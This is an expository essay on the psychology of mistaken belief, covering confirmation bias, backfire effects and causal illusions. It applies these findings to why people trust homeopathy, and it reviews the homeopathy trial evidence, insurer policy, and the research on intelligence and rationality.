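Lee Ross, one of the researchers in the suicide-note experiments, and Richard Nisbett applied these findings to everyday life in their 1980 book *Human Inference*. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's profile, *Richard Nisbett*, describes the book as joining social psychology to the study of judgment and decision-making. Two of its themes apply to beliefs about medical remedies. One vivid case can outweigh a large body of statistics, as when a buyer who has read that a car is reliable is put off by hearing about a relative's terrible one. People also generalise from whoever they happen to meet. Nisbett and Ross mention a school disciplinary officer who thinks the school is full of drug users. A homeopath could make the same mistake if the patients who felt no better do not come back.

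Griffin applied their work to claims of psychic powers. He describes how David Marks and Richard Kammann tested remote viewing, the supposed ability to see a distant place with the mind. In 35 studies, the viewers and the judges were confident that they could match descriptions to places, but the results were never statistically significant. Marks and Kammann then went with a viewer to the places and saw him notice whatever fitted his description and ignore the rest. They concluded that almost any description will match almost any place to some degree.

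Memory can add to the effect. In an experiment from 1980 that Griffin also reports, believers and sceptics watched a demonstration of extrasensory perception (ESP) that either succeeded or failed. Sceptics remembered both outcomes accurately, while believers misremembered the failures.

Thomas Gilovich, another psychologist, argued that such beliefs often need no emotional motive. In *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991) he discusses the belief that infertile couples are more likely to conceive after they adopt a child, which clinical research has shown to be false. Friends and newspapers talk about the couples who adopt and then conceive, but not about those who adopt and don't conceive, or those who conceive without adopting. Believers have little to gain from the idea, and to them it looks like a fact of experience. Gilovich called such beliefs products of "flawed rationality".

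Gilovich then used the same reasoning to explain belief in ineffective health practices and ESP, conceding that we can't always be certain such beliefs are false. Publishers Weekly's review of *How We Know What Isn't So* (1991) praised the first half of the book, but called his treatment of holistic medicine and the paranormal superficial and one-sided, with some of the faults he found in believers. The objection has some force, because explaining why people would believe in a remedy even if it did nothing does not show that it does nothing. For homeopathy, the evidence that it does nothing comes from controlled trials.

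### Does contrary evidence strengthen belief?

Some psychologists have gone further and claimed that evidence against a belief can make committed people more certain of it. In the most famous case, Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined a small religious group in the 1950s whose leader predicted a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the group's faith grew when neither came. They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people relieve by changing whichever belief is easiest to change.

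This evidence has become much weaker. In 2025 Thomas Kelly published *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, based on newly opened archives. He found that members had sought converts well before the prophecy failed and abandoned their beliefs soon afterwards, and that the researchers had interfered in the group's affairs. A classic dissonance experiment has also failed to replicate. The theory predicts that students who freely choose to write an essay against their own opinion will shift towards what they wrote. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that students who had a choice were no more likely to change their attitude than those who had none.

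In a second religious example, a 1975 study, Daniel Batson gave Christian teenage girls material attacking the divinity of Christ. Griffin reports that only the girls who found it somewhat credible became more religious. But Batson could not randomly assign which girls found the attack credible, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their response.

Lord and colleagues' finding of polarisation, the two sides moving apart, depends on people's own reports of how their views changed. Such reports are a poor measure, because someone asked how far a study moved her may answer with which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found polarisation when people reported their own change on the death penalty. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence seldom pushed moderate people to an extreme, and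 that some of what looked like polarisation was people with no opinion forming a moderate one.

The most direct test is Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), which repeated the 1979 experiment online with 50 supporters and 68 opponents of the death penalty. Both sides again preferred the study that agreed with them and again reported moving apart, by even more than the Stanford students had. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. They compared these groups to measure the effect of the evidence without asking anyone to estimate it, and found that views shifted in the direction of the evidence.

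Their largest experiment involved 2,122 Americans, most of them questioned within about two weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw invented findings for gun control, invented findings against it, or no findings. Attitudes to gun laws barely moved. On a separate measure of beliefs, the average was 0.69 among those who saw no findings, 0.72 after favourable findings and 0.62 after unfavourable ones. No group moved reliably against the evidence it saw. An *Errata* notice lists eight corrections to the paper, none of which changes its conclusion.

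Correcting a false claim also seems to backfire rarely. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that correcting mistaken beliefs about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could strengthen them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of that design on different issues and found a backfire in only one. But in two studies, correcting a myth about vaccines made people already wary of vaccines less willing to be vaccinated. Guess and Coppock also point out that an average can hide a few people whose beliefs moved away from the evidence.

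### How far evidence moves people

If contrary evidence usually has a small effect, beliefs must survive it for another reason. In the draft book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that people of all kinds respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. In one experiment, Democrats and Republicans who read a senator's article in favour of a flat tax both moved towards it by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. Typical effects are around five percentage points, and only a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days. Two people who start 60 points apart and both move five points the same way are still 60 points apart, which looks like stubbornness to someone arguing with a relative.

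Even people with professional training may change their beliefs by less than the evidence warrants. In *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), McDiarmid asked 1,096 psychologists to estimate the size of various psychological effects before and after large replication studies. The psychologists changed their estimates, but by less than a Bayesian calculation implied.

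Larger changes are possible when the evidence answers a person's own reasons. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it in three rounds with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo. A control group talked to the model about something else. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. About one person in four no longer leaned towards the theory. These conversations may have worked better than ordinary corrections because a correction addresses the general claim and may miss the reason that matters to a particular believer.

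Esther Boissin, with Costello and others, extended the method in 2025 to beliefs that lack good evidence but involve no conspiracy. Among 955 people, confidence fell in both these beliefs and conspiracy beliefs, and it made no significant difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Courses on pseudoscience can also help. In a 1994 study by Dean Morier and David Keeports, students believed less in the paranormal after taking one, and the Association for Psychological Science cites the study in its *Teaching Tips* when recommending such courses. None of these experiments tried to reduce belief in God.

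### Beliefs that people excuse from evidence

Most of this research assumes that people want their beliefs to follow the evidence and do not notice when they don't. Cusimano and Lombrozo's *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (2021) reviews studies suggesting that many people do not think every belief has to follow the evidence.

In one experiment, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence pointed to a high chance of divorce. Most agreed that it did, and also that he ought to stay optimistic. They judged him more justified in believing that his chance of divorce was zero than in believing that it was 70%. In another experiment, a doctor tells someone that their spouse is unlikely to recover from an illness. Participants thought that this person ought to be more hopeful than the evidence allowed, and the more they thought hope would help the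 spouse, the further their answers departed from the evidence.

People are selective about which beliefs they excuse. Participants wanted someone to judge the odds accurately while deciding whether to open a small business, but to be overconfident after opening it. In a study of scientific and religious believers, most participants accepted strong evidence and expert testimony as good grounds for a belief, but many also accepted "leads to ethical behavior" as good grounds.

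This might help explain why objections have little effect on some religious people. A woman who thinks that her faith makes her kinder, or that she owes it to God to trust him, can admit that an argument against her faith is strong and still think it right to believe. This defence seems to apply less well to homeopathy, since people take a remedy to recover, though someone could value the hope it gives. Cusimano and Lombrozo report that people who insist more on logic and evidence hold fewer religious, supernatural and paranormal beliefs. This correlation could arise because people loosen their standards to protect beliefs they already have.

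## From 1979: how people come to think a remedy works

A woman who recovers after taking a homeopathic remedy sees her recovery as evidence that it works. In 1979 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published experiments on how people judge whether their actions have an effect, and later researchers adapted the method to study why patients trust useless treatments. This research can explain belief in homeopathy only if the remedies are useless, so the evidence about them comes first.

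### What homeopathy claims

The German physician Samuel Hahnemann developed homeopathy about 200 years ago. *Assessing the magnitude of reporting bias in trials of homeopathy* (Gartlehner, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main principles. The first, "like cures like", is that a substance that causes certain symptoms in a healthy person will cure a sick person with similar symptoms. Coffee keeps people awake, for instance, so homeopaths give a remedy made from coffee for insomnia. The second is that diluting a substance makes it stronger, provided the maker shakes the liquid at each step.

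The label on a remedy gives its dilution. C stands for one part in 100, and the number before it is how many times the maker repeated that dilution. One drop of coffee extract in 99 drops of water is 1C, and one drop of that mixture in another 99 drops of water is 2C, or one part in 10,000. A common strength is 30C, or one part in 10⁶⁰.

A mole of any substance, which for table sugar is 342 grams, contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Suppose the maker starts with a litre of water that contains one mole. A litre of the 12C dilution then contains, on average, less than one molecule:

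6 × 10²³ ÷ 10²⁴ = 0.6

At 30C the figure is:

6 × 10²³ ÷ 10⁶⁰ = 6 × 10⁻³⁷

A patient would have to drink about 1.7 × 10³⁶ litres, roughly 1.5 trillion times the volume of the Earth, to expect a single molecule of the original substance. Some remedies are much less dilute. One labelled D6 or 6X is one part in a million and contains plenty of molecules, so the arithmetic does not rule out an effect. Homeopaths accept the arithmetic for the high dilutions but argue that shaking passes some property of the substance on to the water. They would also have to explain why the water keeps the effect of the coffee but not of everything else it has touched.

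### The "memory of water"

In June 1988 the journal *Nature* published an experiment that seemed to support homeopathy. Jacques Benveniste, an immunologist at the French medical research institute INSERM, worked with basophils, white blood cells that release their contents in an allergic reaction. A certain antibody triggers the release, after which the cells no longer take up a dye, so researchers can count the reacted cells under a microscope. Benveniste's team reported reactions even when they had diluted the antibody by a factor of as much as 10¹²⁰. The press called this the memory of water.

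John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, published the paper with a note expressing doubt and on condition that he could send investigators to the laboratory. He went himself with the magician James Randi and Walter Stewart, an American scientist who had investigated research misconduct. While the staff knew which tubes contained the diluted antibody, the effect mostly appeared. The investigators then had the tubes coded, sealed the code in an envelope and taped it to the ceiling. When the people counting cells did not know which tube was which, the effect disappeared.

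The visitors concluded that the researchers had deceived themselves. They also pointed out that a manufacturer of homeopathic remedies paid two of the researchers' salaries. Benveniste compared the visit to a witch hunt and defended his results until he died in 2004, but a British team that repeated the experiment in 1993 found no effect. Deciding whether a faintly stained cell counts as a reaction takes judgment, and expectations can affect even a trained scientist's judgment. Clinical trials hide who is receiving the remedy for the same reason.

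### What the trials found

Researchers have run several hundred randomised trials of homeopathy, and reviewers disagree about what they show. *Clinical research on homeopathic preparations*, a plan for a new series of reviews, concedes that there is little reliable evidence on particular groups of patients. *ENHANCE*, a description of a homeopathic research programme, reports that four trials in the programme's 2024 review of treatments for middle ear infection gave significant results in favour of homeopathy. But only two of the review's nine studies compared it with placebo. The other seven compared it with standard care, where parents can usually tell what their child is getting and may report symptoms accordingly.

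The most favourable recent review is *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023). It covers six meta-analyses, published between 1997 and 2017, of placebo-controlled trials. Five gave a result for all their trials, and in each of these homeopathy did significantly better than placebo. Four gave a result for high-quality trials alone, and the advantage remained in three. Hamre and colleagues concluded that homeopathy works better than placebo. Because their affiliations include the organisation that sets American standards for homeopathic remedies, their review calls for the same caution as a drug company's review of its own drug. Netzwerk Homöopathie, a German group of sceptics, replied in *Inside the data fog* that the review contained nothing new and that its positive result came from a serious error of method.

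Any such review can include only published trials, and Gartlehner and colleagues measured how many homeopathy trials go unpublished. Researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state the main outcome they will measure, so that they cannot quietly drop a trial that fails or switch to an outcome that came out better. Of 90 registered homeopathy trials, 34 were still unpublished at least two years later. Of the 56 published, 14 had changed the main outcome or when it was measured. Of 193 published randomised trials, 103 had never been registered.

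Gartlehner and colleagues then took a 2017 meta-analysis that favoured homeopathy and separated its newer trials into registered and unregistered ones. The effect sizes below can be read like *d*, and positive numbers favour homeopathy.

| Trials | Number | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 2017 meta-analysis | 54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Published 2002–2014, unregistered | 13 | 0.53 | 0.20 to 0.87 |
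| Published 2002–2014, registered | 6 | 0.14 | −0.07 to 0.35 |

The registered trials gave no clear sign of an effect. With only 19 trials, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The difference is a reason to distrust the favourable total, but it does not prove that selective reporting produced it.

In 2015 the Australian National Health and Medical Research Council assessed 57 systematic reviews covering 68 conditions and found no reliable evidence that homeopathy worked for any of the conditions. *Homeopathy effects in patients during oncological treatment*, a review of trials with cancer patients, reports mixed and mostly non-significant results. A favourable meta-analysis on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was retracted because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Paper on homeopathy for ADHD retracted for ‘deficiencies’* (2023).

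In 2005 Aijing Shang, Matthias Egger and colleagues matched 110 homeopathy trials with 110 trials of conventional medicine. In both groups, small and badly run trials showed larger benefits. When the researchers kept only large, good-quality trials, conventional medicine still had a clear benefit and homeopathy did not. Critics replied that only eight homeopathy trials were left, and that a different definition of "large" changed the result.

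It is reasonable to conclude that remedies with no molecules of the original substance left do nothing beyond what a placebo does. The trials alone could reasonably suggest a small effect, since they show a modest advantage over placebo. But an effect beyond placebo would require large changes to our understanding of chemistry, and flawed or missing trials are a much more ordinary explanation.

### Four kinds of case

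To judge whether a remedy helps, we need to know how often people recover with it and how often they recover without it. This comparison involves four kinds of case, which psychologists label with letters.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the remedy | *a* | *b* |
| Did not take it | *c* | *d* |

The contingency, written ΔP, is the chance of recovery with the remedy minus the chance of recovery without it:

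ΔP = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) − *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)

Suppose that 100 people with colds take a remedy and 80 of them recover within a week. Another 20 take nothing, and 16 of them recover. Then:

ΔP = 80 ÷ 100 − 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The remedy made no difference, yet 80 people can say that they took it and got better, while only 16 can say that they got better without it. If only eight of the 20 people who didn't take it had recovered, ΔP would have been 0.4 and there would have been reason to think the remedy helped, even though the number who took it and recovered would still have been 80.

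Alloy and Abramson tested whether people can detect a ΔP of zero. Students chose whether to press a button, watched whether a green light came on, and then judged how much control they had. In some conditions the button had no effect. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey recount in *Bridging the divide* (2019) that people overestimated their control more when the light came on often than when it came on rarely. The experiments became famous because depressed students judged their lack of control more accurately than the others did. A 2022 replication did not find that difference, but many other experiments have found the effect of a frequent outcome.

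Psychologists call this error a causal illusion, which means seeing a causal link between two events that are unrelated but often occur together. Since 2011, a group around Helena Matute at the University of Deusto in Bilbao has argued that it is central to pseudoscience. In a typical experiment, the participant plays a doctor and sees the records of about 50 fictitious patients with "Lindsay syndrome", one at a time. Some patients receive a drug called Batatrim, and they recover as often as those who don't. At the end, the participant rates the drug from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (perfectly effective). The correct answer is 0, but average ratings often lie between 50 and 60.

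Matute and two colleagues published one such experiment in 2011. People read reports of fictitious patients who felt better after a useless treatment. Participants were less inclined to believe in the treatment if they also read about patients who felt better without it, or if they were asked whether it had caused the recoveries rather than how effective it was.

### Frequent recovery and frequent use

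Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of such experiments and identify two conditions that strengthen the illusion. It is stronger when the outcome is common. People judge a useless drug more effective when 75% of patients recover than when 25% do, even though patients in both cases recover at the same rate without it. The illusion is also stronger when the supposed cause is common. People judge the same drug more favourably if 75% of patients take it than if 25% do. Both conditions increase the number of patients who take the drug and recover, and people give most weight to those cases.

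Homeopathy meets both conditions. Chow and colleagues report that Americans use it mostly for colds and similar complaints, which nearly always clear up. People can also take it often, because a remedy with no active ingredient has no side effects.

Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, tested whether side effects change how well a useless drug seems to work. Each of 74 psychology students decided whether to give a drug called Batatrim to 50 patients, 35 of whom recovered whether or not they took it. One group learned that the drug always caused a severe and permanent skin rash, and the other heard nothing about side effects. Students in the second group treated about 34 percentage points more of their patients and rated the drug about 22 points higher. The difference in ratings disappeared once the researchers allowed for how often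 each student had used the drug, so the rash itself did not make the drug seem weaker. A harmless remedy therefore gets used more, which makes it seem more effective and gives people a reason to use it again.

The illusion that a remedy works is weaker in people who expect recovery anyway. Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, give the example of a new drug after which three patients in ten get better. Most of us would think it useless against flu but impressive against cancer, because we know that flu passes and cancer seldom does. To keep such knowledge out of their test, they invented a story in which a chemical might cause a mutation in alien eggs. The mutation occurred in 70% of eggs with or without the chemical. People who had first seen that the mutation was common rated the chemical's effectiveness at 33 on average, compared with 51 for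 those who had not. So keeping in mind how long colds usually last gives some protection against the illusion, but someone who has treated every cold since childhood has never had the chance to learn how long their colds last untreated.

Giving extra weight to cases where two events happen together is often sensible. If someone eats an unfamiliar berry and is violently sick an hour later, that single case is stronger evidence that the berry made him sick than a thousand days on which he ate no berries and felt fine. Both events are rare, so they are unlikely to happen together by chance. The shortcut goes wrong when both events are common, such as taking pellets and getting over a cold.

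### Practice, payment and teaching

Longer experience does not seem to remove the illusion. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, compared students who rated a useless drug after seeing 48 patients with students who rated it after seeing 288. An influential theory of learning predicts that the error should fade as cases accumulate, but the two groups gave practically the same ratings. The first group then saw the remaining patients, answering the same questions after every 48. Their final average rating was 44, compared with 55 for the students questioned only once. Being asked repeatedly how many patients would recover with the drug and how many without it probably drew their attention to that comparison, which people who take a remedy for years are rarely asked to make.

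*Reducing the causal illusion* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) tested whether people judge badly because they have no reason to make an effort. In the first two of its three experiments, each with about 200 people, a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Some participants could earn up to £2 on top of a £1 fee, and lost two pence for every point by which their rating missed the correct answer of zero. They learned of the bonus just before the rating in one experiment, and before seeing any patients in the other.

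In the third experiment, some participants read a short warning that people often misjudge causes, with advice to compare recovery among treated and untreated patients. These participants treated fewer patients and rated the drug lower. The effect was small, about 4% of the variation in ratings, and was clear only among people who believed they had plenty of money to spend on the drug. The warning may not explain all of the effect, because the instructions also changed the goal from curing patients to finding out whether the drug worked. But the failure of the bonus suggests that people think they are already judging correctly, in which case paying them to be careful would not help.

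The largest improvement came from an 80-minute workshop that Barberia, Blanco and colleagues (2013) ran at a summer camp for pupils aged about 14 or 15, described in *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*. The instructors attached a small piece of ferrite to each pupil's wrist, claimed in technical language that it improved mental and physical performance, and had the pupils solve mazes and do balancing exercises. The pupils did each physical exercise first without the ferrite and then with it, so practice alone could improve their performance. The instructors then explained why a fair test needs a comparison, let the pupils find the faults in the demonstration, and revealed that the ferrite did nothing.

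Twenty-nine pupils rated two fictitious drugs before the workshop, and 31 rated them after it. One drug was useless, since six in eight patients recovered with or without it. The other worked, raising recovery from one in eight to six in eight.

| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 75% | 56% |
| Rating of the useless drug | 62 | 31 |
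| Rating of the drug that worked | 70 | 72 |

The pupils rated the effective drug as highly as the others did, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. But they still rated a useless drug at 31. They had also all chosen a technology camp, and they took the test straight after the lesson, when it was fresher in their minds than it would be for an adult choosing a remedy in a pharmacy five years later.

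### From the laboratory to actual beliefs

These experiments show that ordinary observation can lead a person to believe that a useless drug works. It is harder to establish whether people come to believe in homeopathy this way.

Some studies have compared the illusion with what people believe outside the laboratory. Blanco, Barberia and Matute found in 2015 that believers in the paranormal developed stronger illusions than non-believers, partly because they gave the drug more often and so saw fewer untreated patients. In 2020 Marta Torres and colleagues gave 225 people a questionnaire on pseudoscientific beliefs and a task about a herbal infusion for headaches. Those with more pseudoscientific beliefs showed a stronger illusion. But it is uncertain whether the illusion influences the beliefs or the beliefs influence the illusion. A 2023 experiment with 98 people labelled one useless treatment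 conventional and another alternative. People with few pseudoscientific beliefs resisted the illusion better when the treatment was labelled alternative, so existing beliefs also affect performance on the task.

Nearly everyone is prone to the illusion, so differences in proneness cannot be the main thing that separates believers from everyone else. Psychology students in the 2019 experiment gave a useless drug an average rating of 55 after seeing 288 patients. Yet in most Western countries, fewer than one adult in ten uses homeopathy in a given year, according to a review that Gartlehner and colleagues cite. Something else must determine who tries it, and the illusion can help explain why they continue.

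The ratings may also exaggerate the error. When the correct answer is 0 on a scale from 0 to 100, someone who is unsure can only err by rating too high. Vinas and colleagues note that people give lower ratings on scales from −100 to 100, but add that these scales may pull answers towards the middle. In the versions where participants choose whom to treat, someone who treats 45 of 50 patients has only five untreated patients for comparison, so a rating of 50 from that person may mean "I can't tell". Taught and untaught pupils used the same scale, so the scale does not explain the 31-point difference between them.

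Another objection is that real illness is less clear-cut than a record marked "recovered" or "not recovered". Chow and colleagues addressed this by showing each patient's improvement as a number between 0 and 100. People still judged the useless drug more effective when improvement was usually large.

Chow and colleagues describe an experiment by Ion Yarritu and colleagues in which people who had become convinced that a bogus treatment worked then had difficulty learning that a different treatment really did. Such a belief can do further harm outside the laboratory, where a patient who credits her homeopathic pellets with every recovery may find it hard to see that an antibiotic helped her.

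### Why people improve after a useless remedy

In the experiments, the researchers decided how many patients would recover. In ordinary life, people recover for several reasons, the simplest being that most common illnesses end on their own. A cold is usually over within ten days, so someone who starts a remedy on the third day, when the symptoms are worst, is likely to feel better by the sixth.

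Long-lasting complaints vary in severity, which can make a useless remedy seem to work. Suppose a man's back pain each week is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 on a ten-point scale, regardless of the week before. He takes a remedy only in weeks when the pain is 6. The following week, he feels better after two-thirds of his treatments and worse after none. His pain falls by two points on average, from 6 to 4, although the remedy does nothing.

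Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An unusually bad measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Real pain varies less freely from week to week, so the fall would be smaller but would still occur. A control group solves the problem because its members join the trial at an equally bad moment and improve for the same reason.

Doctors are exposed to the same illusion because patients come to them when they feel worst. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* lists regression to the mean and natural healing among the reasons doctors overestimate treatments, including conventional ones. Seeing hundreds of patients improve makes a doctor more confident in a treatment, but she seldom sees the same illness left untreated.

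### Why successes get talked about

People learn about remedies from others as well as from their own illnesses, and the reports that reach them are not a fair sample. Suppose 100 people take a useless remedy for back pain, and within a month 40 feel better and 60 do not. Half of those who feel better tell a friend, but only one in ten of the others does. That makes 20 favourable reports and six unfavourable ones, so 77% of the reports are favourable, although only 40% of the users improved. Even if every report is true, a careful listener who counts them all will overestimate how many users improved.

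de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, measured this distortion using online reviews of a book on the Atkins diet, a low-carbohydrate diet that researchers had tested in clinical trials. Among reviewers who had followed it for about six months, 64 of 69, or 93%, reported losing at least 10 kilograms. In a trial, 19 of 71 people did, or 27%. The average loss after six months was about 25 kilograms in the reviews and about seven in the trials.

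To test whether fake reviews could have produced the gap, de Barra and colleagues divided the reviews into ten periods between 1996 and 2012, reasoning that a publisher would buy fake reviews in bursts, for example when a new edition appeared. The exaggeration was similar in all ten periods. They also found that reviews of herbal and vitamin products for fertility overstated the chance of pregnancy. In further experiments, people shown two diets were more inclined to choose one with typical online reviews than one whose reviews matched the results of trials.

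The Atkins diet does help people lose some weight, so the reviews exaggerated a real effect. The same process could give a useless remedy a good reputation. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* presents a mathematical model in which sick people copy the treatments they see others using and drop those that do not seem to work. Under some conditions, useless treatments spread better than effective ones, because people whose treatment fails stay ill longer and more people see them using it. The model assumes that people copy a treatment without judging how well it works for others, which is probably too simple for patients who can look up trials.

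### Doctors, pharmacies and insurers

Doctors and institutions also influence who tries a remedy. Patients usually have good reason to trust what a pharmacy sells or an insurer pays for, but regulators generally do not require proof that homeopathic products work. In a European survey that Barberia and colleagues cited in 2013, 34% of people considered homeopathy scientific.

In 2010 the UK Parliament's science committee objected that the government accepted there was no credible evidence for homeopathy, yet still paid for it through the National Health Service (NHS) and licensed products for sale in pharmacies, which risked endorsing it. NHS England advised family doctors in 2017 to stop prescribing it. The High Court rejected a challenge from homeopaths the following year, but the remedies are still on sale.

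France's national health insurance used to cover part of the cost of homeopathic remedies. The country's health technology agency reviewed the remedies in 2019 and found too little evidence to justify the coverage. The government halved the reimbursement rate to 15% in 2020 and ended reimbursement in January 2021.

Germany, where homeopathy began, has taken longer. Many statutory insurers, which cover most of the population, have offered it as an optional benefit. SWP's *Homöopathie fällt als Kassenleistung weg* reports that they will no longer be allowed to do so from January 2027. A commission on the insurers' finances had recommended the change, and Apotheke Adhoc's *Keine Erstattung von Homöopathie mehr* puts the saving at about €40 million. That is a tiny part of what the insurers spend, so homeopathy was a cheap way for them to attract customers.

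Educated and influential people opposed the plan. Winfried Kretschmann and Malu Dreyer, both former state premiers, signed an open letter in favour of keeping the benefit, according to *Prominente fordern Erhalt von Homöopathie auf Kassenkosten* (2026). Homeopathic doctors wrote to parliamentary party leaders, and a large manufacturer called the cuts a mistake. Doctors and manufacturers have an income to protect, but many of them have also watched patients recover for years. German patients will still be able to buy the remedies at their own expense.

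## From 1991: whether intelligence protects against bias

Able and educated people can defend a useless remedy. In Germany, defenders of homeopathy included former state premiers and doctors. The American writer Michael Shermer, editor of the magazine *Skeptic*, popularised the explanation that clever people are "skilled at defending beliefs they arrived at for non-smart reasons". In 1999 the psychologist Robert Sternberg heard him lecture at Yale University and asked why clever people fall for strange ideas. Shermer answered in a new chapter of *Why People Believe Weird Things* and in a 2002 magazine column, *Smart People Believe Weird Things*.

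Shermer argues that people mostly get their beliefs from parents, friends, temperament and experience, and look for supporting facts afterwards. He thinks intelligence makes them better at finding those facts. He cited an American survey in which 60% of college graduates believed in ESP, against 65% of people with only a high school education. For magnetic therapy the figures were 55% and 71%, and for alternative medicine 92% and 89%. A degree evidently gives weak protection at best, but a survey of beliefs does not measure whether graduates argue for them more skilfully. Psychologists had begun to test that separately.

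### More arguments, mostly for one side

In 1991 David Perkins and two colleagues reported that people with higher IQs thought of more arguments about a disputed question, but that the extra arguments mostly supported their own side. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) describe intelligence as moderately related to the total number of arguments people give and much less related to the number against their own position.

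Shermer reports a stronger result, that intelligent people were less able to consider other views. A weak relation between intelligence and considering other views does not show this. Suppose one student writes four arguments for her view and one against, and a more intelligent student writes eight for and one against. The second list is more lopsided, but its writer is no worse at seeing the other side.

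Later experiments measured my-side bias in other ways. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues showed students flawed experiments, some of which supported the students' own opinions. Students with greater verbal ability found more flaws whether or not they welcomed the results, but students at every level of ability were harsher on unwelcome results to the same degree. In 2003, Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked students for arguments on both sides of questions such as whether students should pay the full cost of university. The students gave more arguments for their own side, and the imbalance did not depend on ability.

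Stanovich and Richard West then looked for beliefs that follow from people's own circumstances. In studies published in 2007 and 2008, smokers were less likely than others to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and more religious students were more likely to think that religion makes people honest. Stanovich and West found 15 such biases, and higher-ability students were no less biased than lower-ability students on any of them.

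In another experiment they told students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

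Most of these participants were university students, whose narrower range of ability may hide a relationship between intelligence and bias. Similarly, a study of only people between 175 and 180 centimetres tall would find little connection between height and weight. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that several of the correlations were zero, and that ability still varies a good deal within a university.

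### Which errors shrink with ability

Cognitive ability does help people avoid some errors. In one task, participants must assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. It does, but many people reject the argument because they know the conclusion is false. People with higher cognitive ability make this mistake less often.

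Stanovich and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions. Participants in the cigarette task were told to set aside what they knew, and more intelligent people are better at this. The students who judged the German car received no such instruction. On this account, intelligence helps people override a first response once they know they should, but does not make them much more likely to notice that they should.

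In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) sort other errors similarly. Intelligence correlates at about 0.20 to 0.35 with success at tasks such as testing a hypothesis, applying Bayes' rule and judging whether two things are related. Errors such as anchoring and the conjunction fallacy are largely independent of ability when each participant sees only one version of the problem. A student who watches the wheel of fortune stop at 65 does not know that others saw it stop at 10, so nothing alerts her to its influence.

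People who recover after taking homeopathic pellets are in the same position as that student. An intelligent person could easily compare treated with untreated colds if asked, but usually nobody asks.

### Seeing bias in other people

Intelligence does not seem to make people more aware of their own biases. In 2012 West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described common biases to participants and asked how prone to them they and other people were. Participants tended to think others more prone, a tendency the researchers call the bias blind spot. More able participants did not have a smaller blind spot, and theirs was, if anything, larger. Because they do better on most mental tests, they may reasonably but wrongly expect to do better on tests of bias too. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves.

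Shermer and the historian Frank Sulloway found a similar asymmetry when they surveyed people about God. Asked why they believed, 29% cited the design or beauty of the world and 10% cited comfort or meaning. Asked why other people believe, 6% cited design and 26% cited comfort. People may know their own reasons better than a stranger's, but if the respondents resemble other believers, they must be overrating their own reasons or underrating everyone else's. An unbeliever who assumes that faith is always a search for comfort also risks underrating believers' reasons.

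### Intelligence and rationality

Stanovich and West conclude that intelligence and rationality are different. They define rationality as acting in ways that serve one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Intelligence tests measure how well a person solves a problem that someone else has set. A person can do well on them and still think irrationally because they don't check an answer, as in the bat-and-ball problem, or never learned a rule, such as the one for interpreting a medical test. False knowledge, such as a belief in astrology, can also cause irrational thinking. Stanovich and West therefore proposed a separate test that would give a rationality quotient alongside the IQ.

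One objection is that the two overlap more than the early results suggested. A single puzzle is a poor measure of anything, and poor measurement weakens correlations. Psychologists correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If a puzzle has a reliability of 0.4, an IQ test has one of 0.9, and the observed correlation is 0.3, then:

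0.3 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

Stanovich and West reply that intelligence and rationality still differ substantially after such corrections. In 2016 they and Toplak published a full rationality test, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. In 2021 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between rationality and intelligence in 331 people. Both correlations are too low for the two to be identical, but high enough that a very intelligent person will usually be more rational than average.

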